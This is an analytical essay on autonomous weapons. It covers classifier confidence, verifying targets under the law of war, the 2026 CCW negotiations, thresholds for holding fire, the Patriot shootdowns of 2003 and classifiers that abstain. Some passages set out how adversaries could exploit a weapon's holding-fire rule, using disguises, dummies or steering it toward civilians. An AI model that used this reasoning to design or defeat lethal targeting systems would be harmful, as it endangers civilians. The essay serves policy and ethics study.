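| Burnt-out launcher | Often | No, since destroying it gains nothing |
| Launcher whose crew has surrendered beside it | Yes | The crew may not be attacked |
| Lorry carrying rockets to the front | No | Yes |
| Lorry carrying pipes | Sometimes | No |

How much this matters depends on the place. Suppose the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated, with 0.87 for launcher and 0.11 for lorry. Suppose also that 95% of the launchers in the area are in working order, that one lorry in twenty is carrying ammunition, and that neither fact is visible from the air. The probability that the vehicle is a lawful target is then

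0.87 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.83

On an old battlefield where only 60% of the launchers still work, the same sum gives

0.87 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.53

The score is equally well calibrated in the second case, and the munition would attack in both. Recalibrating on pictures labelled "launcher" and "lorry" would not reveal the difference, because those labels record what a vehicle is, not whether anyone may attack it.

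A target's legal status can also change while the munition is in the air. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. Its use made it a military objective, and it stopped being one without any change in its appearance. The ICRC considers the risk of such mistakes significantly lower for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to these targets.

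People's status changes even faster. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered or is defenceless because of wounds, if the attacker recognises this or should. A soldier can gain this protection by raising his hands. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it counts wounded and surrendering soldiers, as well as civilians, among those at risk.

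The ICRC concludes from such cases that nobody can code these legal judgements as numbers. They depend on context, and the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must make them and answer for them. On this view, even a better classifier couldn't make these judgements.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher were more permissive in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), arguing that the rule on doubt doesn't exclude autonomous weapons. If the law forbids an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, people can set a matching limit in the software, make it stricter where there are more civilians, and be held responsible for their choice. Unlike frightened soldiers, a machine would at least apply the limit consistently.

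Schmitt and Thurnher's argument depends on a machine being able to measure its own doubt, and later evidence weakens that assumption. In Lehmann's tests under heavy simulated cloud, most answers were wrong, yet nearly all passed the confidence rule. A limit on doubt is of little use if the software doesn't detect the doubt. Their argument is strongest where matching the target profile nearly settles an object's legal status, as with a missile flying at a ship, and where conditions resemble those in which the weapon was tested. For a lorry that might be carrying rockets, the confidence score doesn't measure legal status.

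A confidence score can't satisfy the rule by itself. It can be one piece of evidence, alongside what the crew knows about the area, the traffic and the vehicle's recent movements, and its value depends on testing in similar conditions. The remaining question is when someone must weigh all this evidence.

### Before launch or after it

A crew that fires at a particular vehicle must verify it first. With the munition, the crew launches twenty minutes before the vehicle appears. In the ICRC's view, the users must have finished their legal assessment by the time they activate the weapon. Since they can't know which object will trigger a strike, they must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

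The crew of the invented munition would have to be confident, across a hundred square kilometres and for forty minutes, that anything the software could take for a launcher would be a lawful target when the munition reached it. They couldn't be confident of that on a road with nine lorries for every launcher. The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. A crew that restricted the same munition to a closed firing range behind enemy lines for five minutes would have far stronger grounds for confidence.

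Sari disagrees about the timing. He divides verification into four elements:

- gathering information about the target
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding what the target is in law
- picking out the actual person or object to be attacked.

He argues that because the duty concerns the actual object, it remains in force until a person or machine has identified that object. Nobody can fully discharge it when activating a weapon that will find its own target. The duty continues after launch, and people and the machine share the tasks it involves.

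The crew decided before launch that rocket launchers are military objectives. The munition's camera gathers information about the long vehicle, and its tracker and classifier pick the vehicle out. The engineers' testing of the network and the 0.80 threshold both serve as checks on the reliability of that information, but only the threshold applies during the flight. On Sari's analysis, a badly calibrated score is therefore a legal defect as well as a technical one, because it undermines a step in the verification.

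His view makes the rule of proportionality harder to apply, because attackers can weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of an attack only after they know that the target is a military objective. If they can't finish verifying the target before launch, they can't finish the weighing then either. Someone must finish it while the munition is in flight, or the crew must have narrowed the possibilities so much that the result is the same for every target the munition might find. Sari notes that researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute have left open how far ahead attackers may make these assessments and how long the assessments stay valid.

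The text supports Sari on timing. Article 57(2)(a)(i) is about the objectives "to be attacked", and Article 57(2)(b) plainly implies that attackers must keep paying attention after the attack starts. But a machine that carries out part of the verification can't be responsible for it, and the ICRC is right that the crew can't shift the blame for a bad strike to the software. In practice, the two positions require much the same of a careful crew. Because the crew can't intervene after launch, they need good evidence beforehand that the machine will do its part of the verification properly in the conditions it will meet, and they need to limit its use narrowly where they lack that evidence.

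### The Geneva text of September 2026

States have been discussing whether to add rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, and they adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The text isn't binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

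The invented munition falls within its definition. According to a United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, explained on the last day how the experts understood the paragraph. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It applies if people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The case is different if the attackers themselves have determined the specific group to attack, such as a particular enemy formation. The munition might therefore fall outside the definition if a crew had located one battery of launchers and sent it against that battery, even with the same software.

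According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. It also restricts systems that can't comply. In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people are to exercise this control, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

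Governments already read the requirement differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control" and "human judgement" create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control at every phase. It also stated that, for a country outside Additional Protocol I, "must" in the text refers only to existing obligations, and that accepting the wording doesn't make it customary law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

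Earlier drafts would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, which would have allowed attacks on the launcher but not on the lorry full of rockets. The July draft no longer included that restriction, and in its working paper the ICRC asked the experts to restore it and to add a ban on weapons that target people. Neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's summary of the adopted text mentions either provision.

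The group's 2023 report is a milder precedent. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it dealt with limiting the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. It also listed mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records In den Bosch telling delegates on 3 September that part of the draft's section on control was essentially in line with that report. The chair's later summary and Human Rights Watch's account don't mention deactivation, so neither supports a claim that states agreed on a firm duty to build it in.

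The most important changes for confidence scores came in the last two days. The July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. On 3 September, Armenia still welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The chair's summary retains a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement could support a demand for test results in snow or on a new road, but a government could also satisfy it with much less.

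Of the missing words, "reliability" may matter more than "explainability", because it was the closest the draft came to requiring that somebody know how often the classifier is wrong. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that explanations of a system's output mostly help the engineers who design it and trace its faults. They do much less for the people who use it in the field, and may even encourage them to trust it too much. If he is right, the crew loses little without "explainability".

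### What the Review Conference decided

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By September, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties had supported negotiating binding rules, according to figures from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by Human Rights Watch. But the conference works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

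The parties settled on a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate" and that, according to the conference's Swiss president, participants agreed on "develop" instead. He expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the existing law of war and which they can only regulate.

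Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. Any protocol the experts recommend in 2028 would bind only the states that join it.

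## Should uncertainty lead a weapon to hold fire?

The law of war tells attackers to check their targets but sets no numerical level of certainty. Whoever programs the munition must therefore decide what it does about a vehicle it may have misjudged. One answer is that it should hold fire, and the argument for this runs as follows:

1. An attack requires a well-supported belief that the target is lawful.
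2. High epistemic uncertainty removes that support, even when the confidence score is high.
3. Holding fire is possible and usually does less harm than firing, because nobody can undo a strike.
4. So when epistemic uncertainty is high, the weapon should hold fire.

Suppose the long vehicle is the folded drilling rig, which the network scores at 0.97 for "launcher" because it was never trained to recognize rigs. The score doesn't account for the chance that the vehicle is a type missing from the training data, so a crew that understood this would have little reason to believe it. The munition can also wait, since it has twenty minutes of fuel left and nobody aboard, whereas diving on the rig would kill its driver.

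If holding fire usually but not always does less harm, the argument supports a default that people can set aside in particular circumstances. It doesn't support a complete ban on firing under doubt.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target. A correct strike gains G compared with holding fire, and a false one costs H. If holding fire has a value of zero, the expected value of firing is

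pG − (1 − p)H

Firing is better than holding fire when this is greater than zero, which means when p(G + H) is greater than H, or

p > H / (G + H)

Only the ratio of H to G matters.

| Cost of a false strike | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| H = G/4 | 20% |
| H = G | 50% |
| H = 4G | 80% |
| H = 19G | 95% |

The crew's engagement threshold of 0.80 therefore makes sense if they think attacking a lorry is four times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, and if the score is a calibrated probability that the target is lawful. Any fixed threshold implies such a ratio, though few crews would put it that way. Chow's rule for when a classifier should withhold an answer uses the same kind of calculation.

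G already includes whatever harm the launcher would do if it survived, so the more dangerous the launcher, the lower the threshold.

### The case for a fixed minimum

The 20% row is the most awkward. Suppose that a launcher kills eight people on average if it survives, and that a strike on a lorry kills two, so H = G/4. In 100 attacks at exactly 20% confidence, the munition would destroy 20 launchers, saving 160 people, and 80 lorries, killing 160. Under the formula, the munition breaks even at 20% and should attack at 21%, even though nearly four in five of the vehicles it destroyed would be civilian lorries.

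In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects this reasoning, which he calls the Balancing Approach. He argues that it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. In his view, it overlooks that killing people is morally worse than letting them die, and that killing civilians intentionally is morally worse than killing them unintentionally.

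Haque argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill someone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, whatever the military gain. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises with how bad a mistake would be, and killing still counts for more than letting die. Except in rare cases, a planned killing of someone who poses no immediate threat requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers who can't or won't reach the required certainty must hold their fire.

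Haque needs the minimum as well as the extra weight on killing, because the extra weight alone can leave the threshold too low. Suppose H counts double. With H = 4G, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%. With H = G/4, it rises only from 20% to 33%, so the munition would still attack vehicles that are probably lorries. A minimum of, say, 50% would prevent those attacks.

In a reply, *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) keeps a minimum but replaces reasonable belief with preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean "more likely than not". She argues that relying on soldiers' beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. One such problem with an autonomous weapon is that it has no beliefs, though engineers can test whether its evidence meets a standard. Ferzan also objects to giving killing extra weight above the minimum. She considers this double-counting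 and thinks the extra weight should matter little where combatants owe duties to one another, as a crew does to comrades under rocket fire.

*In Dubious Battle*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, goes further. It argues that the use of thresholds in the ethics of killing is flawed and that a broader decision-theoretic approach is better. One difficulty with any minimum is that a tiny change in probability can reverse the verdict. If the minimum is 50%, no number of lives saved could justify an attack at 49%, but a modest gain might justify one at 51%. A decision theorist can avoid the 20% result without a minimum by giving H a higher value, since the formula doesn't require all lives to count equally. Raising the threshold to 50% in the example would mean counting each person the munition kills by mistake as much as four whom it fails to save.

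The disagreement is therefore about whether saving enough lives could ever justify attacking people who are probably civilians. For a weapon, a minimum also has a practical advantage, because the crew must set the threshold before launch, when they can only guess at G and have reason to guess too high.

### What epistemic uncertainty adds

The crew may not know p exactly. Suppose tests show that answers like this one are equally likely to be right 98% of the time or 70% of the time. The expected value of firing is then the average of 0.98G − 0.02H and 0.70G − 0.30H, which is 0.84G − 0.16H. A crew that knew p was exactly 84% would calculate the same expected value. For a single choice between firing and holding fire, expected value depends only on the mean of p, not on the spread around it.

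This looks like trouble for the premise about epistemic uncertainty, but the score on the screen isn't the mean. Suppose 0.97 is accurate for familiar vehicles, but there is a 30% chance that this vehicle belongs to a type the network never learned, and only one in ten of those is a launcher. The crew's probability should be

0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.71

This is below the threshold of 0.80. Even after the crew have corrected the mean, the remaining uncertainty can affect what they should do, because they usually have options other than firing at once or never firing.

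Suppose there is an 84% chance that a vehicle is a launcher (p = 0.84), and that hitting anything else does four times as much harm as hitting a launcher does good (H = 4G). Firing at once is worth 0.84G − 0.16 × 4G = 0.20G. If the munition first asks an analyst who can identify the vehicle with certainty, it gains G when the vehicle is a launcher and otherwise holds fire and loses nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 0.84G, more than four times as much. Even if the launcher might escape in the meantime, asking is still better unless the chance of escape is above about 76%.

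A further look has this value only if it could change the decision. If it could move the estimate only to 0.82 or 0.90, the munition would fire either way and the delay would achieve nothing. A second pass over the drilling rig by the same network may be just as useless, but a person who knows what rigs look like could correct the mistake. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average for someone who uses it properly, but gathering information in war usually takes time.

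Haque argues that soldiers have a duty to look again: they must accept as much risk as it takes to reach the required certainty, and must take further precautions unless these would add substantially more risk to themselves than they would remove from civilians. This duty is easier to meet with an unmanned munition because a second pass puts no crew at risk, though troops within range of the launcher may be at risk during that pass.

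Some decision theorists think a mean is not enough when nobody knows the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

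Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this preference into a formal rule in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a range of probabilities, works out the worst expected result of each option across that range, and picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose the chance that the vehicle is a launcher lies anywhere between 0.70 and 0.98, and again H = 4G. Counting only losses, the worst expected result is 0.30 × 4G = 1.2G for firing and 0.98G for holding fire. A crew following the rule would therefore hold fire, whereas a crew that used the midpoint of 0.84 would attack.

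However, the same rule can favour firing where ordinary expected value would not. If H = G/4 and the chance lies between 0 and 0.38, the midpoint of 0.19 is just under the 20% threshold for firing. But firing loses at most 0.25G on average, while holding fire can lose 0.38G, so the rule favours firing. Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour attack when a missed engagement is a graver error than a false one, though it favours restraint when the reverse is true. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) also object that people who follow such rules may turn down free information, which would be undesirable in a weapon.

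**Shared errors.** An army may use hundreds of munitions that run the same software. Suppose it launches 100, each with a 5% chance of attacking a lorry by mistake. If their errors are independent, about five will make this mistake, and the number will exceed ten in only about one in a hundred such launches. If every error comes from one shared flaw, there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 100. The average is five either way, but 100 mistaken attacks in one afternoon could do far more than twenty times the harm of five, for instance by widening the war.

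Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, regards shared errors as a key difference between autonomous weapons and those that need a person's approval for each attack. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to all make the same one. Shared errors also make checking more valuable. An army that launched ten of its hundred munitions and checked what they hit before launching the rest might discover the flaw in time.

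### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The premise that holding fire usually does less harm is weakest in missile defence. A ballistic missile may carry a chemical warhead and leaves defenders little time, while firing at a false alarm in an empty sky wastes only an interceptor. When G is large and H is small, a low threshold for firing makes sense.

Patriot, a US Army system that fires interceptors from the ground at missiles and aircraft, operated largely automatically during the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

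The board judged that the automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March, local time). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded signal, had probably lost power. With about a minute to decide,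 the Patriot crew fired at the aircraft.

The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide rather than just the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked full information about nearby air traffic. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. In this case, waiting a few seconds would probably have saved two lives, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and they thought they were the target.

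A cautious standing order might not have prevented the shot. UPI (2003) described three firing conditions for Patriot crews. "Weapons free" allowed them to fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, and "weapons tight" only at aircraft positively identified as hostile. "Weapons hold", the strictest, still allowed self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Because the perceived threat came from the software's classification, a wrong classification could lead a crew to fire in self-defence even under "weapons hold".

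Commanders then changed how the batteries operated, and did so again after the second shootdown. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is the main source for the table's account of these changes. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on Patriot operators' vigilance.

| Period | Restraint on firing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the Tornado | The crew could decline to fire | Tornado shot down, two dead |
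| After the Tornado | Launchers on standby, with the system still in automatic mode | US Navy F/A-18 shot down on 2 April, one dead |
| After the F/A-18 | No firing without Air Force permission, even in self-defence | No further launches |

Standby was meant to hold fire so that commanders could take a second look. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready released it to fire, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

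The official summary differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. The summary doesn't explain how the operators were misled. Hawley's account does, but he wrote it many years later. Scharre's similar version relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

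If Hawley is right, a system with a hold-fire setting fired because the person releasing one safeguard didn't realise it was the only one left. If the official summary is right, the operators treated agreement as proof. They were all wrong, but each report of a missile made the others more confident, just as an ensemble can agree on the drilling rig. Human operators can evidently share errors too, at least when they depend on similar radars and software.

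The last change shows how holding fire can be dangerous. Hawley thinks the new rule took Patriot out of the fight, because crews often have too little time to ask the Air Force for permission to engage a ballistic missile. He calls it lucky that no more missiles came.

The formula would have favoured firing rather than following such a blanket rule. If a missile that got through killed 20 people and a mistaken shot killed two, the threshold for firing would be 2/22, or 9%. Patriots had been right in nine of their eleven engagements, or 82%. Scharre notes that Army investigators still called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable.

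The 82% also combines very different alarms. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, whereas the one supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single case can't establish a rate, but the inquiry's criticism of the criteria suggests that anti-radiation missile alarms deserved less trust than ballistic missile alarms. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. A sensible default would have allowed quick fire at ballistic missiles and required much more evidence before firing at anything that could be an aircraft.

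### Missed engagements and deliberate doubt

Missed engagements also cause deaths in less extreme cases. In January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed US troops. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). If so, holding fire on a possible friend led to these deaths.

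The threshold formula accounts for such deaths through G, so they favour a rule of restraint that varies with the threat over an absolute one. They don't show that the munition should attack doubtful vehicles. A defender who lets a drone through has no second chance, but the munition can keep circling, and the army can look for the launcher by other means. The objection is strongest when the vehicle is already raising its launch tubes.

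A weapon that holds fire when uncertain also gives its opponents a reason to create uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss note that armed groups at a disadvantage in conventional warfare have learned that failing to distinguish themselves from civilians complicates attacks on them. An enemy who knew the munition's rule could protect its launchers by covering each one with a tarpaulin and an unfamiliar frame.

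Lowering the threshold would be a poor answer because it would endanger civilian lorry drivers, who did nothing to create the doubt. The enemy could also exploit it. Scharre warns that adversaries can manipulate any autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict. If the munition attacks doubtful vehicles, an enemy can waste its warheads on cheap dummies, or steer it towards civilians and publicise the result. Better sensors and other sources of information would reduce the enemy's advantage without moving the risk onto bystanders. Until the army has them, it will miss some launchers, which is a real drawback of holding fire by default.

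### Doubt that the weapon cannot detect

A more basic objection is that the rule depends on the weapon detecting when its classification is likely to be wrong. The tests described earlier, such as those under heavy simulated cloud, give little reason to expect that it will. A munition programmed to hold fire when its confidence is low would still attack the drilling rig, because its confidence would be high.

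This is a strong objection to relying on the weapon's uncertainty estimate, but it doesn't refute the premises. If the software can't detect when its score is unsupported, people have to decide beforehand where there is enough evidence to trust it. The munition then holds fire by default unless tests have shown that its classifier works on these roads, at these angles and in this weather.

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, accepts autonomous weapons for engagements with low uncertainty, such as a strike on a mapped building that people have already selected. She excludes them "for now" from engagements with high uncertainty, in which a moving, unknown target appears on or near the battlefield, because computer vision fails on unfamiliar scenes. She gives the example of a network that misidentifies a school bus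 in unusual positions, such as lying on its side. Networks have improved since 2019, but more recent tests on new terrain and unknown aircraft types suggest that her reason still holds. Her rule would exclude the invented munition's search for launchers.

Cummings's example of high uncertainty involves human pilots rather than an autonomous weapon. On 14 April 1994, US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard (GAO 1997). The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was in contact with the F-15s, didn't know. She cites an investigation that counted 130 human errors.

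The case supports the argument for restraint, since holding fire would at worst have let two Iraqi helicopters go. But neither it nor more recent incidents suggest that people are reliable in such conditions. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a US Navy cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024 and narrowly missed another, an error that a Navy investigation called entirely avoidable. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had misidentified them, shortly after an Iranian drone killed six American service members in Kuwait. All six F-15E aircrew survived.

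Cummings therefore treats her exclusion as temporary. She wants strict certification instead of a ban. A weapon for moving targets would have to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances, at both identifying targets and responding to unexpected events. She also wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection when such weapons cause accidents. If a weapon ever passed, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. Her standard is demanding because, as she acknowledges, engineers don't yet know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something. It also leaves a gap, since a weapon could beat human pilots on average even if every weapon in a fleet made the same error.

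### Whether certainty would be enough

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if its accuracy were certified. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its expert on unlawful killings, questioned whether it could ever be right to let machines decide whom to kill. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that killing in war should be done for the right reasons, and that even a machine that never made a mistake would not act for reasons at all. On their view, the munition should hold fire even when the vehicle is certainly a working launcher with its crew aboard.

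A common reply is that an artillery shell has no reasons either, and that the people who fire it supply them. The munition's crew also had reasons for attacking launchers. Critics can answer that an artillery crew has chosen what to aim at, whereas nobody decided that the people in this particular vehicle should die. How much this matters depends on whether a decision about a class of targets can substitute for a decision about each one. The classifier's accuracy is irrelevant to that question. The objection is much weaker against missile defence, where the intended target is another machine.

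## Classifiers that can decline to answer

The munition's network outputs a class for every image, even pure noise, because the software picks whichever class has the highest score. A weapon meant to hold fire when a classification is uncertain needs a classifier that can also abstain, which means giving no answer when a stated condition for answering is not met. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe abstention as a third decision, added to the usual two classes, that expresses doubt.

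Abstaining is different from answering "not a target". If the network classifies the long vehicle as a lorry, it may be wrong, and the tracker may then drop the vehicle and the army may record it as civilian traffic. If the network abstains, the vehicle remains unidentified. The network's third class, "anything else", is also an answer, because it implies the vehicle is neither a launcher nor a lorry.

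The munition holds fire both when the classifier abstains and when it labels a vehicle "not a target", so a simple design can merge the two. A munition that attacks at a launcher score of 0.80 and otherwise flies on treats a "launcher" scored at 0.75 exactly like a "lorry" scored at 0.99, although only the first is worth a second look. Merging them also distorts test results. In the district with 10 launchers and 990 lorries, a network that abstained on every vehicle would appear 99% accurate if testers counted each abstention as "not a target".

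### Chow's rule

When should a classifier abstain? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the aim is the lowest expected cost, so the classifier should abstain whenever answering would cost more on average than abstaining. Let p be the probability of the most likely class, C the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of abstaining. If right answers cost nothing, the classifier should abstain when

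(1 − p)C > R, which means p < 1 − R/C

If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.80.

The same reasoning applies to a weapon, although its two kinds of error are not equally serious. Suppose a false engagement carries a loss of 4, a missed engagement a loss of 1, and another circuit a loss of 0.2, which includes the risk that a launcher escapes in the meantime. If the probability that the long vehicle is a launcher is 0.87, the munition's three options compare as follows.

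| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer "launcher" and attack | 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 |
| Answer "lorry" and leave | 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 |
| Abstain and circle again | 0.20 |

With these losses, the munition should attack only when its confidence is above 0.95, dismiss the vehicle only when its confidence is below 0.20, and otherwise abstain and fly another circuit. Without the option of another circuit, the threshold for attacking would be 0.80, so a second look that adds only a small loss raises the confidence needed to justify an attack. If the second look added a loss of 0.8 units or more, abstaining would never be worthwhile.

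Chow also showed that testers can work out a classifier's error rate without labelled pictures, from how its abstention rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 makes the classifier abstain on 100 more objects. If the probabilities are right, about nine of those 100 answers would have been errors, and adding up the errors for each such step gives the total. If the probabilities are wrong, the total is wrong too, so a crew in unfamiliar country could calculate too low an error rate from overconfident scores.

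Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, and reports that this gave better results on images from several remote sensors. The munition's makers could likewise require a higher score for "launcher" than for "lorry". This would help if the network were generally overconfident about launchers, but not in a case like the drilling rig.

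### Confusion and non-declaration

In *Modeling confusion for autonomous systems*, Stover and Gibson (1992) argued that a system that reacts to aircraft needs an explicit way to represent confusion, a state in which mutually exclusive classes, such as civilian and military, have similar confidence scores. The system could then decide whether to react or keep gathering data.

They used fuzzy classifiers, whose scores don't have to add up to 1. An aircraft could score 0.9 for both civilian and military because it resembled both, or 0.1 for both because it resembled neither. Softmax would turn either pair into an even split, making the two cases indistinguishable.

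Friend's 2007 dissertation for the US Air Force, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, labels these two cases separately. An object that resembles more than one known type is a "non-declaration", and one unlike anything in the training data is "out-of-library". A launcher half hidden by trees would ideally get the first label and the drilling rig the second. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, similarly wants identification software to convey ambiguity and ignorance, as well as uncertainty, to its users.

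Chow's rule also needs costs, and *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) notes that the cost of confusing hostile and friendly objects is hard to quantify. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, avoided explicit costs by limiting the error rates and how often the system could decline to declare, then searching for the sensors and thresholds that performed best within those limits. A commander may well find it easier to agree to such limits than to assign a cost to killing someone by mistake.

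Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, extended this approach to target types missing from the training data. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings met the limits with one classifier, compared with 1% for another. Users have little room for error in choosing a setting when few of them work.

In *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems* (2008), Leap re-ran Friend's method on radar images of ten known vehicle types, five hostile and five friendly, mixed with unknown types. The ranges in the table cover two radar polarisations.

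| Radar looks averaged | Accuracy on known types | Accuracy at separating known from unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–96% | 70% |
| 5 | 96–97% | 68–72% |
| 10 | 98% | 59–62% |

Averaging ten looks improved the classification of known vehicles but made the system worse at separating them from unknown ones. It caught more of the unknown types but also wrongly rejected more of the known ones. Leap's own detector for unknown types had worked on synthetic data. On the radar images, it was right only about half the time, even at one of the easiest viewing angles, because the known and unknown vehicles had such similar features.

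### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers now study abstention mostly under the name of selective classification. A selective classifier answers only when some measure of confidence reaches a threshold. That measure can be the ordinary confidence score, though *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many alternatives come from methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Two numbers describe the result:

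coverage = answers given / all objects

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose the munition's makers test its software on 1,000 contacts (objects the detector has found), then repeat the test on a new front with the same threshold.

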